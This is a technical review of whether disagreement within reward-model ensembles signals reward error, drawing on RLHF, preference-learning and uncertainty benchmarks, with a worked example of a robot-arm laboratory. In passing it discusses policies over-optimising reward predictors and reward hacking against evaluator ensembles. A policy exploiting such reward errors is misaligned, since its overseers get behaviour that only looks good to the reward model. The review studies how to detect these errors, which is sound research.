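Disagreement may still have been informative despite this result. A predictor of the same size trained on all the comparisons agreed with the human labellers on only about 62% of the Reddit test set, and guessing would give 50%, so a better selection rule had little room to improve accuracy. Gleave and Irving also considered that the selection rule might have been poor, or that all the comparisons might be about equally informative.

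They therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained a reward predictor (the oracle) on the full human dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn at random from those probabilities, so they knew the amount of label noise exactly. For each comparison, they measured error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities.

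The rank correlation between disagreement and reward error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the highest value found. By the study's estimate, disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variance in error (0.36 squared). Larger models did modestly better. Resampling the labels seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

When trained on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model nevertheless predicted probabilities that were well calibrated against human choices. When it predicted that people would choose a summary 70% of the time, they did about 70% of the time. A laboratory that checked only calibration would not have discovered that disagreement predicted the errors only weakly.

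Gleave and Irving call the estimates unreliable and think this largely explains why choosing labels by disagreement failed. Compared with the 0.45 in the idealised example, however, their correlation of 0.36 seems to reflect a limit on how well any such measure could do when typical errors don't vary much, more than a failure of the ensemble. The comparison is rough, because typical errors in their data could be distributed quite differently from those in the example. Still, it suggests that a correlation in this range isn't enough to tell whether the ensemble is bad or the errors are hard to predict.

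The same example may also explain why the correlation rises with ensemble size. Noise in the measured spread would lower the example's correlation from 0.45 to roughly 0.3 with 3 members, but only to about 0.44 with 42, so the improvement should soon level off. Gleave and Irving, however, extrapolate from their results that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

They list other limits to their findings. They studied only summarization, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat, and suggest estimating how much any selection rule could gain. Their procedure could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, although newly written pairs might have been more informative. They also tried only one kind of ensemble, and suspect its members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained model.

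The paper does not give the size of the subset in the oracle experiment, so readers can't tell how many labels the correlations correspond to. The oracle is itself a language-model reward predictor, and human experts may care about things that neither it nor the ensemble represents. If so, the shared error relative to human judgments would be larger than the experiment could measure.

### A benchmark of four uncertainty methods

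*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods that earlier work had mostly used one at a time. Only two of them are ensembles in the usual sense.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on one frozen backbone | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of small trainable additions to the backbone's layers (LoRA adapters) | 4 billion |
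| Dropout | 20 predictions from one fine-tuned language model, each with a random part of its final features switched off | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | a formula for a single linear head on a frozen backbone | 32 billion |

The head ensemble also has a penalty that keeps each head near its random starting weights, to preserve differences between them. The Bayesian linear head needs no members at all. If $z$ is the feature vector of an answer and $z_i^{+}$ and $z_i^{-}$ are those of the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$, its uncertainty is

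$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The uncertainty is large if $z$ points in a direction in which the labelled pairs hardly differed.

The researchers trained predictors on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested every predictor on RewardBench, whose comparisons cover chat, safety and reasoning. Some backbones were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned as reward predictors on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers tuned each method's settings on about 1,000 further comparisons, rejecting those with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above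 0.01 and picking the remaining setting with the best ranking score.

This score combines accuracy with confidence. If $w$ is the share of comparisons the predictor gets right, $c_T$ the confident true rate and $c_F$ the confident false rate, then

$$\text{RS}_\alpha=\frac{c_T}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{c_F}{(1-w)+\alpha w}$$

With $\alpha=0$, it is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong ones that are confident. With $\alpha=1$, it is $c_T-c_F$. The benchmark uses $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise.

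The compromise makes it hard to read the results as evidence that disagreement tracks error, because a better score in the benchmark may reflect better predictions, better uncertainty estimates or both. Suppose one predictor is right on 80% of comparisons, with a confident true rate of 50% and a confident false rate of 5%. Its ranking score is about 0.46. A second predictor is right on 90% but is confident about everything, so its uncertainty estimate is useless, yet it scores about 0.62. With $\alpha=0$ the order would be reversed, with about 0.38 for the first predictor and 0 for the second.

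No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The choice of backbone had a larger effect than the choice of method. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better on the Skywork models than on the general-purpose ones, where they fell behind the two methods that fine-tune more of the network. The breakdown of the score in the appendix shows that the Skywork models had higher accuracy as well as a higher confident true rate, so some of the improvement came from better predictions. A laboratory with 50 labels could still use a suitable backbone, if one exists, to bring in what other people learned from millions of comparisons, although a reward model trained for chat would contain little information about blocks and boxes.

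Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. According to the appendix, the confident false rate fell with model size, but more slowly than the confident true rate rose. If a predictor's error rate dropped from 30% to 15% while its confident false rate dropped only from 6% to 5%, it would make fewer confident mistakes, but the share of its mistakes that were confident would rise from 20% to 33%. Someone using uncertainty to find the mistakes would then catch a smaller fraction of them.

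Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. The exception was the head ensemble on the general-purpose backbone with 32 billion parameters, whose bound error rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting. The low bound errors elsewhere are only mildly reassuring, because the benchmark tends to build wide intervals.

These experiments don't test disagreement when labels are scarce. Even the smallest training set has more than a thousand times as many labels as the laboratory, and so does the data used to train the Skywork backbones. The benchmark also has no oracle reward, so it can't measure how disagreement relates to the size of the error on individual answers.

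### Errors among the most certain predictions

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained reward predictors on numerical scores from three datasets of language-model responses, then measured each method's error on the half of the test set where it was most certain. For comparison, they measured the error of a predictor without an uncertainty estimate on a randomly chosen half.

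| Dataset | Mean squared error, random half | Mean squared error, ensemble's most certain half | $R^2$, random half | $R^2$, ensemble's most certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.357 | 0.395 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.563 | 0.632 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.850 | 0.881 |

The squared error was lower in the ensemble's half than in the random half on every dataset, and on UltraFeedback it was lower by about two thirds. But $R^2$, the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions explain, rose only a little. Dividing the squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the true scores, which on UltraFeedback was about 3.4 in the random half and 1.3 in the ensemble's half. The ensemble's members apparently agreed most on responses whose true scores were close together, which would be easier for any predictor. The lower error could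 still be valuable to the laboratory, whatever its cause. But if the laboratory mainly wants to tell good recordings from bad ones, the improvement is much smaller than the squared errors suggest.

The comparison also mixes two effects, because the error on the random half comes from a different predictor. An ensemble's average may be more accurate everywhere, whether or not its disagreement predicts error. A cleaner test would compare the ensemble's error on its most certain half with its own error on a random half. Several other methods, including the one that Pan and colleagues propose, did better than the ensemble on all three datasets.

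### Choosing labels by disagreement

Disagreement has its longest record of success in simulated robots and games. Christiano and colleagues compared selecting comparisons by disagreement with selecting them at random, using an ensemble in both cases, so the difference comes from the selection alone. They used 700 oracle comparisons per task on simulated robots, with five runs of each method, and 5,500 on Atari games, mostly with three runs. According to Gleave and Irving, disagreement made better use of the labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

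Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning, with simulated teachers who may make mistakes, skip questions or call two clips equally good. They tested rules for choosing which pairs of clips to ask about on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned using PEBBLE, in which the agent first explores without labels so that the early questions cover varied behaviour. Over ten runs, the robot walked better when pairs were chosen by ensemble disagreement than when they were chosen at random. Choosing the pairs about which a single predictor was least certain also led to better walking than random choice, so the benefit was not specific to ensembles. Choosing pairs to cover the recorded behaviour evenly did no better than random choice.

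The single-predictor rule did not help on the text summaries, possibly because people's choices are noisy, as Gleave and Irving describe. But several of the simulated teachers always prefer the clip with the higher reward, so uncertainty in predicting their choices reflects only gaps in what the predictor has learned.

In the robot experiments, with a teacher who could declare ties and a budget of 2,000 questions, the uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the others but produced better agents. A pair of clips with nearly equal rewards can split an ensemble even if every member's scores are almost right, because tiny errors can change the predicted winner. Disagreement about the winner may therefore identify near-ties as much as large errors. Lee and colleagues think the pairs these rules chose carried more information, which is plausible, but they did not measure whether reward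 errors were larger on those pairs.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) worked in a setting closer to the laboratory's, where all the behaviour comes from a fixed set of recordings. They compared ensembles against dropout, and disagreement against an estimate of how much information each answer would provide. Ensemble disagreement did best. They measured disagreement as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of members that prefer the first clip. This is zero whenever all members prefer the same clip, even if they are all wrong.

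Later results on control tasks are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted disagreement because, of the *B-Pref* selection rules, it had reliably produced the best agents. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs out of a pool ten times as large as it needed. Choosing pairs at random recovered most of the achievable performance, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered considerably more than how the pairs were chosen.

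Random choice isn't always safe, however. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that on some problems, a learner that picks prompts at random is very likely to end up with a substantially worse policy, because it may never sample the one prompt that matters. The laboratory has a mild version of this problem, because soft blocks appear in only 300 of its 10,000 unlabelled recordings. Ten random labels would miss them all about 74% of the time. Choosing by disagreement could do much better if the ensemble members disagree about soft blocks.

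For language models, the clearest gain comes from process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) put an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone and used it to filter 100,000 mathematical solutions. They sent a solution to a larger language model for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction was not confident enough or the heads disagreed too much. With half the labels, their model scored 0.673 at finding mistakes, matching one trained on the full set and beating random selection by 3.3%. It later reached 0.680 with 62.5% of the labels.

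Disagreement contributed to this result, because using both criteria worked better than using only disagreement or only the confidence of the average prediction. With disagreement alone, performance improved with more heads up to about 32. This contrasts with the summarization result, but the experiments differ in task, labels and scale. The process-reward labels came from a model, which may be more consistent than people comparing summaries, and half of the 100,000 solutions is still 50,000.

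### Why better task performance is weak evidence of tracking

All these experiments measured the performance of an agent or a predictor. An agent's performance can be a poor guide to reward error. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots trained with 1,400 oracle comparisons did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the predictor departed from the true reward in a helpful way, by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

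An agent's performance is even weaker evidence of reward accuracy when the agent learns from fixed recordings. Shin and colleagues found that on many standard benchmarks, agents trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did as well as, or better than, agents trained on the true rewards. The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered much more than the reward. They therefore ran their own comparisons on tasks where a constant reward does badly. If the laboratory's recordings mostly show competent attempts, a good controller would be little evidence that the reward predictor was accurate, and even less that disagreement had found the predictor's errors.

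Gains from penalising disagreement are ambiguous because some may come from averaging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward predictors on 46,000 prompts and used a much larger reward model as the oracle. They then optimised a language model against the ensemble's average score, its lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers with noise-free labels, all three methods improved the final oracle score by up to about 30% over single predictors. The plain average doesn't use disagreement, so much of that gain must come from averaging. With 25% of the labels flipped, using the average eventually led to worse answers, while using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not. This is better evidence that disagreement helped identify harmful errors.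 It doesn't rule out errors shared by every member, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that these can pose a high risk even when disagreement is low.

### Evidence with fewer than 200 labels

A brief search found no direct measurement of disagreement against reward error with fewer than about 200 labelled episodes. The only direct correlations found were Gleave and Irving's, for text summaries and an unstated number of training labels. The control experiments used closer to 200 labels, with 700 comparisons for the simulated robots, but they measured the agent's performance rather than reward error. Their labels were also collected during training, as the agent produced new behaviour, whereas the laboratory has to choose from existing recordings.

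The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in simulation. Researchers could take 10,050 recordings from a simulated arm with a known reward, reveal the reward for 50 of them, train an ensemble on those 50, and correlate disagreement with error on the other 10,000. With so many test recordings, the sampling error in the correlation would be tiny. The result would still depend on which 50 recordings had labels, so they would need to repeat the procedure with perhaps 20 different sets of 50 and report how much the correlation varied. They could also leave one kind of object out of every labelled set, to see whether disagreement increases on recordings of that object, where a warning is most needed.

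## Shared pretrained backbones and the loss of diversity

A laboratory with 50 labels has to start from a pretrained backbone, and ensemble members that start from the same backbone begin with the same representation of every recording. How much this limits their disagreement depends on how much of the network each member trains separately. This table lists the designs from most shared to least shared. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights.

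| Design | What each member has of its own | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear heads on a frozen backbone | One weight per feature | The features of every episode |
| Multilayer heads on a frozen backbone | A small network that combines the features | The features of every episode |
| Low-rank adapters | Small changes to the backbone's layers, and a head | The backbone's original weights |
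| Full fine-tuning from one checkpoint | Every weight, once training has changed it | The backbone's starting weights |
| Separately pretrained models | The backbone and the head | The labels, and often similar pretraining data |

The compute required rises in the same order, because with adapters or full fine-tuning the laboratory has to process all its recordings once per ensemble member instead of once in total.

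### Episodes with the same features

Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the features that a frozen backbone computes from episode $\tau$, and $h_m$ for the head of member $m$, so that $r_m(\tau)=h_m(\phi(\tau))$. If two episodes have the same features, then for every member

$$r_m(\tau_A)-r_m(\tau_B)=h_m(\phi(\tau_A))-h_m(\phi(\tau_B))=0$$

The heads cannot disagree about the difference in score between these two episodes, regardless of how many heads there are, how they are built or how they are trained. They may disagree about the score itself, but by the same amount on both episodes.

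More labels wouldn't help. Suppose the backbone computes the same features for a wooden block in the box, which the expert scores at 0.8, and a squashed one, which the expert scores at 0.4. If the labelled set contains equally many of each, the squared loss pulls every head's prediction towards 0.6. The members agree, but each is wrong by 0.2 on every such recording.

Exactly equal features are probably rare, but nearly equal ones cause a milder form of the same problem. For linear heads with weights $w_m$, the difference in scores is $w_m\cdot\delta$, where $\delta=\phi(\tau_A)-\phi(\tau_B)$. To score the two recordings 0.4 apart, a head needs a weight of 4 along $\delta$ if $\delta$ has length 0.1, but only 0.4 if $\delta$ has length 1. The usual penalty grows with the square of the weight, so it is 100 times larger for the smaller feature difference. When $\delta$ is small, the penalty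 therefore pushes all the members toward giving it little weight.

The laboratory can test for this without the expert, since marking which recordings show a soft block takes no judgement about reward. It could then train a classifier to tell soft blocks from wooden ones using only the backbone's features. If a good classifier does no better than guessing, heads on that backbone have little chance of responding to softness. If it succeeds, the information is available in the features, but heads trained on 50 wooden-block labels may still not use it.

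### Linear heads with and without a penalty

For linear heads, it is possible to work out exactly where disagreement comes from. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of labelled episode $i$. The squared loss with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ is

$$L(w)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot z_i-y_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

For any $\lambda$ above zero this function is strictly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point:

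$$\hat w=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_iz_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_iy_i$$

This formula does not depend on the random seed, so fully trained heads of this kind never disagree. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression and describes plain ensembles as failing a simple sanity check. The Bradley-Terry loss with the same penalty is also strictly convex, so fully trained heads also agree when the labels are comparisons.

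Without the penalty, the heads differ. The gradient of the squared loss is a weighted sum of the labelled feature vectors, so gradient descent can only move the weights in directions that those vectors span. Fifty vectors span at most 50 directions, so if the backbone produces 2,048 features, the weights keep their random starting values in at least 1,998 directions.

Split the feature vector $z$ of a new episode into a part inside the labelled directions and a part $z_\perp$ outside them. Once training has fitted the labels, all heads agree on the first part. If each starting weight is an independent random number with standard deviation $s_0$, the expected squared disagreement is

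$$\mathbb{E}[d^2]=s_0^2\,\lVert z_\perp\rVert^2$$

Suppose the laboratory scales every feature vector to length 1, and half the squared length of a soft-block recording's vector lies outside the labelled directions. The disagreement is about 0.35 with $s_0=0.5$, about 0.035 with $s_0=0.05$, and zero if all the heads start at zero, although the labels are the same in all three cases. The formula doesn't include the expert's scores, so reversing every score wouldn't change the disagreement.

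This disagreement has some use, because it is larger for recordings whose features are less like those of the labelled ones. It ranks recordings in nearly the same order as the formula for the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* does when that head's penalty is weak. But its size depends on the choice of initialization, so it would match the size of the error only by luck. It also treats all 1,998 directions alike, so a recording made in evening light could produce as much disagreement as one of a squashed block, although only the squashing affects the reward.

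With a weak penalty and a short training run, the heads keep part of their starting weights in the directions that the labels don't constrain. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies those weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, 90% of the starting weights remain after 1,000 steps, 37% after 10,000 and almost nothing after 100,000. The laboratory could therefore get large, moderate or almost no disagreement from the same labels by changing when it stops training.

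### Ten linear heads on one language model

This matters when interpreting the experiment in two papers on language-model rewards. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) and *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan describe ten independently trained reward models that score the same answers quite differently. According to their appendices, the ten models are linear heads on one frozen backbone. They first fine-tuned Gemma-2B-it, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, with a single head on roughly 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained only the heads on the same comparisons.

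They measured how much the ten scores varied on RewardBench, and how much the heads varied in their estimates of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Test set | Median variance of the preferred answer's score | Median variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

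The right-hand column would be zero if the heads differed only by constants, but it isn't. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* concludes that the spread reflects "meaningful variance in learned preferences, rather than superficial noise". But random heads that had never seen a label would also disagree about differences in reward, so this test can't distinguish learned preferences from the remaining effect of the starting weights.

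The training details suggest that differences in starting weights may account for much of the spread. There were far more comparisons than the 2,048 features, so the labels probably constrained every direction in feature space, and fully trained heads would have ended up very close together. But the heads were trained for only 2,060 steps, with a learning rate that began at 0.00001 and fell along a cosine curve. The optimizer, AdamW, normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so a weight could move only about 0.01 in total. New heads in language models commonly have starting weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If these did too, training could not have removed most of the initial differences between them.

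Differences in data order can't explain the spread, because all ten heads trained on the same batches at the same time. One of the ten had been through the earlier round of training, which would set it apart from the other nine. Measuring the spread before head training began would show how much of it was already there.

The low variance on reasoning questions is also ambiguous because a right and a wrong solution may differ in only one step. If the backbone computes nearly the same features for both, the heads must agree about the difference between them, whether or not the heads are right. Banerjee and colleagues interpret the low variance as a sign that the heads' preferences are more consistent on these questions.

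*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* also tests whether the variance is useful in training. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with the ensemble's average score and 80 times with a method that also uses the variance. A larger reward model served as the oracle. The trained model scored worse than the original in 29% of the ordinary runs and 5% of the variance-aware runs, while the two methods' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. Ordinary training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The variance-aware method multiplies that penalty by the variance of the heads' scores, which averaged more than 4 on every RewardBench test set. If the variance was similar in training, the second method's penalty was about four times as strong, which might have made the results steadier even if the variance contained no information.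 A control with a constant penalty of the same average size would show whether the variance itself helped.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* also describes an ensemble whose whole backbone was trained along with its heads. It has 20 linear heads on a language model with about 1 billion parameters. Because the heads share one backbone, each head still gives the same score to two answers with the same features. Banerjee and colleagues report that the variance differed little between real candidate answers to a prompt, so disagreement is of little use for ranking them. Their theory also assumes that the reward estimates are centred on the true reward, which rules out shared error, the main risk with a shared backbone.

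### Multilayer heads and network width

A head with a hidden layer has many good weight settings, so different random starts can lead to different reward functions even with a penalty. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that, unlike in the linear case, plain ensembles of neural networks improved on a single network in classification. Multilayer heads on a frozen backbone can combine its features in different ways, but they can't recover anything the features leave out. The benefit may be modest. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) reports that, in earlier work on image classifiers, ensembles that duplicate only the last layers helped less, and less consistently, than ensembles of whole networks. Single networks were sometimes better at separating their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

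Making the heads wider may reduce the disagreement again. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* tests this on networks trained from scratch on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each ensemble had ten networks with two hidden layers, and the widest networks were 64 times the basic width. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, while disagreement shrank on the digits and on unfamiliar images such as photographs of clothing.

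The wider ensembles were nevertheless slightly better at telling clothing from digits. They were scored by the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen digit, which depends only on how the pictures rank. Disagreement can therefore lose most of its size and still rank inputs well. A good ranking may be enough for choosing recordings to label, but a laboratory that subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward would have to increase the multiple whenever it used wider heads. The ranking may also not be as good on harder data. The same paper cites Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that detection became significantly worse as similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 got wider.

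If the proposed explanation is right and a wide network acts like an average of, say, 16 independent parts, the variance between networks falls by a factor of 16 and their disagreement by a factor of 4. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* looked for such parts in a single wide network by searching for ten ways to switch off some of its weights, so that the resulting sub-networks differed as much as possible but still classified the training digits well. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This is consistent with the explanation, but the search was designed to find sub-networks that differ, so it would probably have found some disagreement even if the explanation were wrong.

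The paper also makes a more speculative link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training leads every network to the same function whatever its random initialization. This is true only if the networks all start with the same output, such as zero. Otherwise, each network keeps part of its random initial function wherever the labels don't determine the answer, as linear heads do.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning

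Adapters let members change the features themselves. A low-rank adapter leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'_m=W+B_mA_m$$

If $W$ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B_m$ has 8 columns and $A_m$ has 8 rows, so the adapter has 32,768 numbers to train, less than 1% as many. With its adapter, a member can learn to separate a soft block from a wooden one even if the original backbone gave them the same features, as long as an earlier layer still distinguishes them.

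The members may still learn similar things. In the standard recipe, $B_m$ starts at zero, so all the adapted backbones are identical at first and only the heads differ. With 50 labels and a short training run, the backbones may remain similar.

One remedy is a diversity penalty, a loss term that pushes ensemble members apart. Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, place the adapters' matrices side by side and reward a large nuclear norm, the sum of the combined matrix's singular values. This favours adapters that change the backbone in different directions. For two adapters that are each a single column of length 1, the norm is about 1.41 if the columns point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular.

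Adapters with different weights can still give similar scores on the recordings that matter. One might respond to the lighting and another to the colour of the table, while both ignore the squashing. A penalty that raises the spread of the members' scores can also make the ensemble less accurate. By the identity that Krogh and Vedelsby used, the squared error of the ensemble's mean equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. If the average squared error is 0.09 and the spread is 0.01, the mean has a squared error of 0.08. A penalty that raises the spread to 0.04 improves the mean only if the members' average squared error stays below 0.12. Even if the mean improves, the added disagreement may not be informative, since the penalty can increase the spread on recordings that every member used to score correctly.

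In full fine-tuning, ensemble members can change every weight, but they tend to stay close to the checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues explain that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually settle in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss is low throughout. Averaging the weights of several such networks often produces one that works well, which would be surprising if the networks had found very different solutions. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their fine-tuned members were too similar.

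### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much diversity a shared checkpoint removes. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the part of the pretraining text each copy read. They fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward predictors for each task and size.

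The 25 predictors had similar accuracy on familiar data. The largest ones agreed with human choices between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For answers from a chat assistant, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

Differences appeared when the predictors picked the best of 64 new summaries for each post. Two of the largest predictors from the same pretraining run chose the same summary 43% of the time, while two from different runs did so only 26% of the time. For the smallest predictors, the figures were 59% and 30%. Random choices would match less than 2% of the time. Training a language model on one predictor's scores made the predictors' rankings of that model's summaries diverge further, especially between predictors from different pretraining runs.

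The next table shows the average score given to the best of 64 summaries by the predictor that picked it, by predictors from the same pretraining run, and by predictors from other pretraining runs.

| Parameters | Predictor that picked the summary | Same pretraining run | Other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

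The summary that a predictor scores highest out of 64 tends to be one that it overrates. At the largest size, the excess in its score is 0.53 when measured with predictors from other pretraining runs, but only 0.25 when measured with predictors from the same run. At the two smaller sizes, predictors from the same run detect less than a third of the excess that the others do. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore miss more than half of the error that separately pretrained predictors detect. Even separately pretrained predictors share some errors, so the true excess may be larger.

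The algebra of shared and independent error explains this pattern if the error has a third part, $b_p$, that belongs to pretraining run $p$:

$$r_m(\tau)-r^*(\tau)=s+b_p+\varepsilon_m$$

Suppose $b_p$ has mean zero and variance $v_b$ over pretraining runs, and $\varepsilon_m$ has variance $v$ as before. If all $M$ members come from one run, they share $b_p$ and it cancels out of their disagreement, but if each member has its own run, their $b_p$ errors are independent.

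| Ensemble | Expected squared error of the mean | Expected squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | $s^2+v_b+v/M$ | $v$ |
| A separate run for each member | $s^2+(v_b+v)/M$ | $v_b+v$ |

With $s=0.1$, $\sqrt{v_b}=0.2$, $\sqrt v=0.1$ and five members, the first ensemble has a typical error of about 0.23 and a disagreement of about 0.1. The second has a typical error of about 0.14 and a disagreement of about 0.22. The second ensemble's members are individually no more accurate than the first's, but their average is more accurate, and the ensemble's disagreement is no longer smaller than its error.

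Ensembles with separate pretraining runs also had larger measured gains. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest predictors to pick the best of 64 summaries and counted how often a still larger reward model scored the pick above an ordinary summary from the same language model. It did so 90% of the time for five-member ensembles with separate pretraining runs, 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% for single predictors. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the predictors, so it may have shared some of their errors. When a language model not trained on those comparisons was the judge, separately pretrained ensembles also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on chat answers.

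Those win rates come from picking answers by the members' average score, without using disagreement. When the researchers subtracted the standard deviation from the average, the win rates were 89.5% and 87.2%, no better than before. Subtracting it helped slightly at the smallest size, raising the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% with separate pretraining. The experiment shows clearly that separate pretraining makes members' errors more independent, but it gives little evidence that the extra disagreement is a good warning of error in individual answers. The predictors were also trained on many labels, about 22,000 comparisons for the chat task.

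### Transfer with 1,000 labels

Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared sources of diversity with far fewer labels. They used 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, ranging from classifying flowers and satellite photographs to estimating distances in simulated scenes. They fine-tuned up to 60 networks per task, then built an ensemble of up to 15 by repeatedly adding the network that improved it most on 200 held-out images.

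| What varied between members | Average accuracy over 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a single network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seed | 76.5% |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining data | 76.8% |
| Pretraining seed and data, and random alterations to training images | 77.6% |

Most of the improvement over a single network came without any variation in pretraining, so members from one checkpoint still differed enough for averaging to help. Varying the pretraining seed added another 1.6 percentage points. In a separate test on ImageNet, with many more labels, ensembles of networks pretrained on different data were also more accurate on unusual images, such as drawings and blurred photographs, beating ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning settings by an average of 2.2 points.

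Mustafa and colleagues measured accuracy, not disagreement, so their results show only that the members' mistakes became more independent. They also found that ensembles trained from scratch on 1,000 images did worse than one fine-tuned network, which rules out the most obvious way to get diverse members. A laboratory with 50 labels would be even less likely to succeed with that method.

### What diversity costs in accuracy

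Different backbones help only if each one suits the task. When Mustafa and colleagues chose pretrained networks at random instead of picking suitable ones, accuracy fell on all three groups of tasks, most noticeably on ordinary photographs. Their selection method takes little computation. For each labelled image, it uses a backbone's features to find the most similar other labelled images and checks whether their labels match. They then fine-tune the backbones that often pass this check. The laboratory could do the same with its 50 recordings by checking whether similar features go with similar scores. The result would be rough, because a backbone that passes on 70% of 50 recordings could easily have a true rate anywhere from the high 50s to the low 80s in percent.

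Trying more candidates may lower accuracy when labels are few. Mustafa and colleagues also fine-tuned all 244 networks in one pool with four settings each and built ensembles from the resulting 976 candidates. Test accuracy was 76.2%, slightly below the 76.4% they got when they first narrowed the pool to 15 networks and fine-tuned only 60 candidates. They suspect that the selection procedure overfitted to the 200 held-out images.

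Combining different model families makes it easier to get members that make different mistakes, but the members may also differ in quality. Zhou and colleagues paired a large image classifier with a much smaller one, often with a different architecture. When the two were weighted equally, a much weaker small model made the predictions significantly worse than those of the large model alone. They avoided this by learning a weight for each model from held-out data. The pair then improved accuracy fairly consistently once the small model added at least 10% to the computation. The pair's confidence also separated the large model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the large model's own confidence did. However, they measured uncertainty by the confidence of the combined prediction, not by disagreement between the models.

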